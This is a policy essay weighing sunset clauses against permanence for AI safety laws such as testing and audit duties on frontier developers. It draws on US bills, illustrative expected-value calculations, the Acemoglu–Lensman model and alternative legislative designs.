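Unlike the frontier laws of California and Illinois, some federal proposals would put an end date on safety duties. Under the draft Great American AI Act, large developers' transparency and audit duties and a freeze on state laws would all end after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would bar companies from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal testing program. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

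### Why a safety rule might need an end date

New technology can make a sensible rule absurd. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* describes an American rule that requires lorry drivers to set out warning triangles when they stop at the roadside. A driverless lorry has nobody on board to do this, so its owner might have to pay someone to ride along. Regulators had not approved the alternative of putting warning lights on the lorry.

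Compute thresholds could go out of date faster. The Center for Data Innovation points out that a definition of frontier AI burdens fairly harmless models if it is too broad and misses dangerous ones if it is too narrow. A fixed threshold can become both too broad and too narrow, because cheaper computing lets ordinary models cross it while better algorithms let dangerous ones stay below it.

Political assumptions about AI can also change within months. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recounts that the Trump administration had dismissed national security risks from AI for months before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. The White House soon ordered a voluntary testing program, and on 12 June its use of export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a related model from the public. Here the old policy had become too weak.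 An expiry date makes legislators reopen a weak rule, but it leaves them with no rule if they can't agree on a stronger one.

The second argument for expiry is that few people have a reason to review a rule that stays in force anyway, while an expiry date means someone has to decide by a set day. Frazier adds that legislatures review their statutes far less often than agencies review their regulations. Frazier also takes the high rate of changes in President Obama's look-back as a sign that many statutes need repair, but agencies had chosen which rules to review. The argument for expiry doesn't depend on that inference.

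Legislators may also accept a temporary rule when they would reject a permanent one. Suppose a permanent safety law has a 20 percent chance of passing and a three-year version has a 50 percent chance. If Congress has a 70 percent chance of renewing the temporary law each time it is due to expire, and never revives it after a lapse, the law, once passed, is in force for an average of 7.6 of its first 12 years. After accounting for each version's chance of passing, the temporary law provides 3.8 expected years of protection and the permanent law provides 2.4. The permanent law would do better if its chance of passing were above about 32 percent.

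The evidence that time limits win votes is mixed. Broadband Breakfast presents the three-year term of the Great American AI Act as an attempt to make the bargain politically workable. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws cut it from ten years to five, and the Senate still removed it almost unanimously. Opponents also have reason to distrust a time limit. Frazier warns that legislators may win them over by promising a faithful review, then make the law permanent without one. An expiry date therefore attracts more support if it is likely to end the law, but that also makes a good rule more likely to lapse.

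### How a good rule could be lost

The benefits of an effective safety rule are hard to see. If developers test their models and fix the dangerous ones, the public sees the cost of the tests and no disaster, which is also what it would see if the tests were useless. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was in a similar position when it gave its aircraft impact rule an expiry date, because it had estimated the rule's costs but never its benefits. Requiring developers to record each dangerous ability they find and remove before release can partly avoid this problem by giving supporters of a testing rule evidence to present when it comes up for renewal.

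Companies may also care more about the renewal than the people the rule protects do. Suppose a testing duty costs five developers $200 million a year each and gives 300 million people protection worth $10 a year each. The total benefit is three times the cost, but each member of the public has only $10 a year at stake. Supporters also have to win every renewal vote to keep the duty. If they win each one with probability 0.9, the duty has a 59 percent chance of surviving five renewals.

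This argument assumes that the companies are united against the rule. A developer that already tests its models may want the law to make its competitors do the same. Sunset reviews in Florida and Texas also ended arrangements that organised industries wanted to keep. Still, Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not pay for harms spread across society. Some developers would probably drop an expensive test soon after the law stopped requiring it.

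Each renewal also opens the rule to amendment. The Regulatory Review describes critics' warnings that changing the EU AI Act under American pressure could undermine hard-won protections. Legislators later postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but added two bans in the same amendment.

A short lapse could do lasting damage. Suppose six developers each release a new model every three months. If a testing duty lapsed for six weeks, as the cyber information-sharing law did in 2025, about three models would be released untested even if nobody changed their plans, and some companies would bring releases forward. If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model during the lapse, renewing the duty would not undo the release.

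The agency would also suffer if its specialists left when their program ended. Bullock argues that governments cannot build technical expertise in days or even months. Bullock also argues that a statute can be worth having even under an administration that neglects it, because officials can use its powers once the political will appears. A statute with an end date might need that administration's support to be renewed. LawAI, a research institute, recommends that governments avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need later. On that view, an end date makes more sense for rules that burden companies than for a regulator's staff and powers.

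Short terms also limit what legislators can learn before they vote. The draft Great American AI Act gives large developers up to a year to hire their first auditor. If Congress began work on renewal six months before the three-year term ended, it would have about 18 months of audits to consider. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the same draft would extend the cyber information-sharing law through fiscal year 2035, much longer than the draft's safety duties would last.

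### Weighing the two mistakes

A simple rule can compare the risk of keeping a bad rule with the risk of losing a good one. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Expiry is better than permanence if:

p·B·r > (1 − p)·G·s

Here p is the chance that the rule has become harmful by the expiry date, B is the harm from keeping a harmful rule, and r is how much expiry lowers the chance that a harmful rule persists. G is the benefit lost when a good rule lapses, and s is the chance that a good rule lapses.

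With p = 0.4, B = 1, r = 0.6 and s = 0.3, the left side is 0.4 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.6 × G × 0.3 = 0.18G. Expiry is better only if G is below about 1.33, which means that losing a good rule must do less than about a third more harm than keeping a bad one.

The result depends on the length of the term. Suppose a good rule has a 10 percent chance of becoming harmful each year and nobody repairs it. The other numbers in the table are unchanged.

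| Years before expiry | Chance the rule has become harmful (p) | Expiry is better if G is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 3.74 |

The limit on G also depends on how well legislators can tell good rules from bad ones, which r and s together measure. If they let rules lapse at random, r and s are equal, and with p = 0.4 the limit falls to 0.67. If they still drop most bad rules but only one good rule in ten (s = 0.1), the limit rises to 4. A well-staffed review before the deadline could therefore matter more than the deadline itself. The record of American state sunset reviews can't be used to estimate s, because nobody knows how many of the abolished agencies deserved to survive.

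A small chance of catastrophe can make permanence better than expiry. Suppose the loss from letting a good testing duty lapse, G, is normally 0.5. The left side is then 0.24 and the right side 0.09, so expiry is clearly better. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lapse coincides with a catastrophe the duty would have prevented, and the loss from that catastrophe is 2,000, G rises by 2. The right side becomes 0.45, and permanence is better.

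The answer changes if the chance of such a catastrophe exceeds 1 in 2,400. Regulators cannot tell from experience whether the chance is that high, because by the rule of three, ruling it out would take about 7,200 similar lapses without a catastrophe. They have to rely on judgement about how a catastrophe could happen.

Bad rules can also cause catastrophic harm. A badly designed testing duty might push risky work inside companies, or delay a model that could have helped stop a pandemic. If keeping the bad rule also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 2,000, B rises to 3 and the left side to 0.72, so expiry is better again. And if a vague mention of catastrophe were enough to make a rule permanent, drafters would include one in every AI rule.

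*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a George Washington University paper from September 2026, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies but treats extreme risks and extreme benefits separately. For these, it advises regulators to specify the extreme outcome first, then prepare for it with methods such as scenario planning. It also advises them to prepare to cope with any circumvention and backlash they cannot prevent.

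Under this approach, drafters who want a permanent duty would have to name the catastrophe and explain how the duty would prevent it. A duty to test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons could qualify, but the EU's duty on companies to train their staff in AI probably could not, so whether it should expire would depend on the ordinary comparison of costs. At each review, officials could also ask whether the named scenario is still possible, which is more useful than counting the years in which it did not happen.

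### How quickly quiet years should reassure a regulator

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model when to relax restrictions on a technology whose danger is unknown. Each sector of their model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology leads to a disaster, the damage in each sector that uses it grows with the technology's capability, and some sectors cannot switch back.

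People in the model begin with an estimate μ₀ of the chance that a disaster will ever come, and lower it by Bayes's rule while none arrives. If a disaster that is on its way arrives at a rate of λ per year, their estimate after t quiet years is:

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) ÷ (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming (μ₀) is 20 percent. If one is coming, its arrival rate (λ) is 0.05 per year, so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The duties in the draft Great American AI Act last three years. Three years without a disaster would lower the probability only to 17.7 percent, and ten years would lower it to 13.2 percent.

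A planner who wants the best result for society lets a sector switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Adoption therefore starts slowly with the least dangerous sectors and speeds up later. With the example's numbers, adoption reaches every sector in about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and in almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster progress calls for more caution because the possible damage grows faster, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large gains still to come.

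Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. Regulators can correct this with a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore. As long as no disaster occurs, the tax changes each year by roughly:

g − λ(1 − μ)

Here g is the yearly growth in the technology's capability. Growth raises the tax, and learning lowers it. In the slower-growth case, the tax initially falls about 1.4 percent a year. If a coming disaster instead took 50 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.02), the tax would initially rise about 1 percent a year and would never fade. The tax fades to zero only if λ is greater than g.

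This is an argument against fixed expiry dates for rules that guard against a growing danger. Such a rule should weaken gradually, and only if regulators learn about the danger faster than it grows. But Acemoglu and Lensman also find some use for an end date. If regulators can't set a different tax for each sector, they can still do better than no regulation by barring the technology from the most harmful sectors until a suitably chosen time.

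Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out most of the politics of renewal, because its planner adjusts the rules perfectly, without lobbyists or missed votes. The rules in the model also govern how companies use a technology, whereas a testing duty applies to developers before release. The finding that faster progress calls for slower adoption depends on damage growing with capability. If damage stays fixed, faster progress calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that the right parameter values are extremely uncertain.

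They also assume that people learn at the same rate however widely companies use the technology. A safety rule makes this assumption harder to defend, because preventing disasters also makes years without a disaster less informative. If a rule stopped nine disasters in ten, the effective rate would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and three years without a disaster would lower the estimate from 20 percent only to 19.8 percent. Legislators who repealed the rule because they took those years as proof of safety would be removing the protection that had prevented disasters.

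### Designs between permanence and expiry

Legislators can combine a deadline with a safer default. Suppose a law requires anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model to test whether it can help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. The law also requires them to send the results to a federal agency on a set form 30 days before release. The table shows how different designs would affect these requirements.

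| Design | If nobody acts by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sunset clause | Developers can release models without testing them |
| Expiry of details only | The duty continues, but the compute threshold and the form lapse |
| Conditional sunset | The duty ends only if the agency has missed its review |
| Automatic extension | The duty continues for another six months |
| Fallback | An earlier, simpler duty takes its place |
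| Required vote | The duty continues, and legislators have broken their own rule |

Even an ordinary sunset clause needs careful drafting. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would end the testing program after seven years, but it sets no end date for the ban on releasing a model without taking part in the program. Read literally, the ban would then make every release illegal, because nobody could take part anymore. A court might well decide that the ban had ended too, but the drafters could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

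Lawmakers could let only the details of an AI safety law expire, because some parts of a law go out of date faster than others. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) find in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but give companies less certainty. They recommend starting mainly with principles under close supervision and probably adding specific rules over time. The duty to test could therefore be permanent, while the list of tests, the form and the threshold expire every two years.

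The law must still define whom it covers if the threshold lapses. A test based on company size could serve as the backup. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of particular models.

Opponents can get around this design by leaving the duty intact but shrinking its coverage. New York's RAISE Act originally covered some models trained by distillation, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that the March 2026 amendments removed this provision. Letting officials move a threshold in only one direction carries a similar risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would have officials review its compute threshold at least every two years but would only let them raise it. If better algorithms made models below the threshold dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

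Under a conditional sunset, the agency would have to publish a review of the testing duty every three years, and the duty would end if the agency missed the deadline. The health department's withdrawn rule used the same threat. An agency head who disliked the duty could let it expire by not publishing a review, and one who liked it could preserve it with a hurried ten-page report. The threat works better if a missed review penalizes the agency rather than the public, for example by transferring the review and its funding to an outside body.

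Automatic extensions reduce the chance that a safety duty lapses only because no vote takes place. Suppose the duty's supporters would win a vote but have only an even chance of getting one in any six-month period. If they start six months before the deadline, the duty has a 50 percent chance of lapsing. Two six-month extensions cut that to 12.5 percent. But if the law allows unlimited extensions, leaders who want to avoid the subject can let the duty renew forever, and the sunset clause has no effect. If the law allows only two, opponents can still make the duty lapse by blocking a vote for another year.

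The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders expire by default. It was proposed on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

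Expiry is easier to justify here, because the order restricts one company on urgent evidence and a single official can renew it. But the secretary could issue a final order only while the provisional one was in force, and could not issue a second provisional order on materially the same facts. A secretary who missed the 45-day deadline could therefore lose the power to stop a model that was still dangerous, which would give the developer a strong incentive to cause delay.

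**Fallback to an earlier rule.** If the testing duty expired, developers might still have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, as California's law already requires. A fallback like this lowers G, because the public loses only part of its protection. State laws could be the fallback for a federal duty if the federal block on those laws expired at the same time. The drafters would need to specify that the old state laws revive, because the Great American AI Act would stop states from "continuing in effect" laws on AI development as well as from enforcing them.

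Companies that prefer the fallback, meaning the rules that apply if a safety rule expires, will try to block renewal. Who gains from delay therefore depends on how strict the fallback is. If it required the agency to approve every release, developers would want Congress to renew the expiring testing requirement, but campaigners who preferred agency approval could block the vote. If the fallback is an older rule, its definitions may also be outdated by the time it returns.

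**Required vote.** The duty would stay in force, but each chamber would have to hold a recorded vote on it every five years, after receiving a review. Members could no longer avoid taking a position, as House leaders did over the assault weapons ban. But a chamber can usually waive its own procedures, and its leaders could hold the vote late at night or attach an unrelated amendment. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill instead requires a vote to change its compute threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but the old one would stay until Congress approved the change by joint resolution. That protects the duty from a hostile official, but it also lets opponents keep an outdated threshold by never holding a vote.

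Making the testing duty permanent but letting its details expire seems the best starting point, because a lapse in the duty could be catastrophic, while the threshold and the list of tests will go out of date within a few years. If the agency has not replaced the details when they expire, the old ones could stay in force for up to six months, after which company size could determine who must test. A missed review could trigger both an outside review and a required vote. Officials could still weaken the duty by adopting easy tests. To make this harder, the law could require them to publish their reasons for dropping a test and the results of the last models that failed it.
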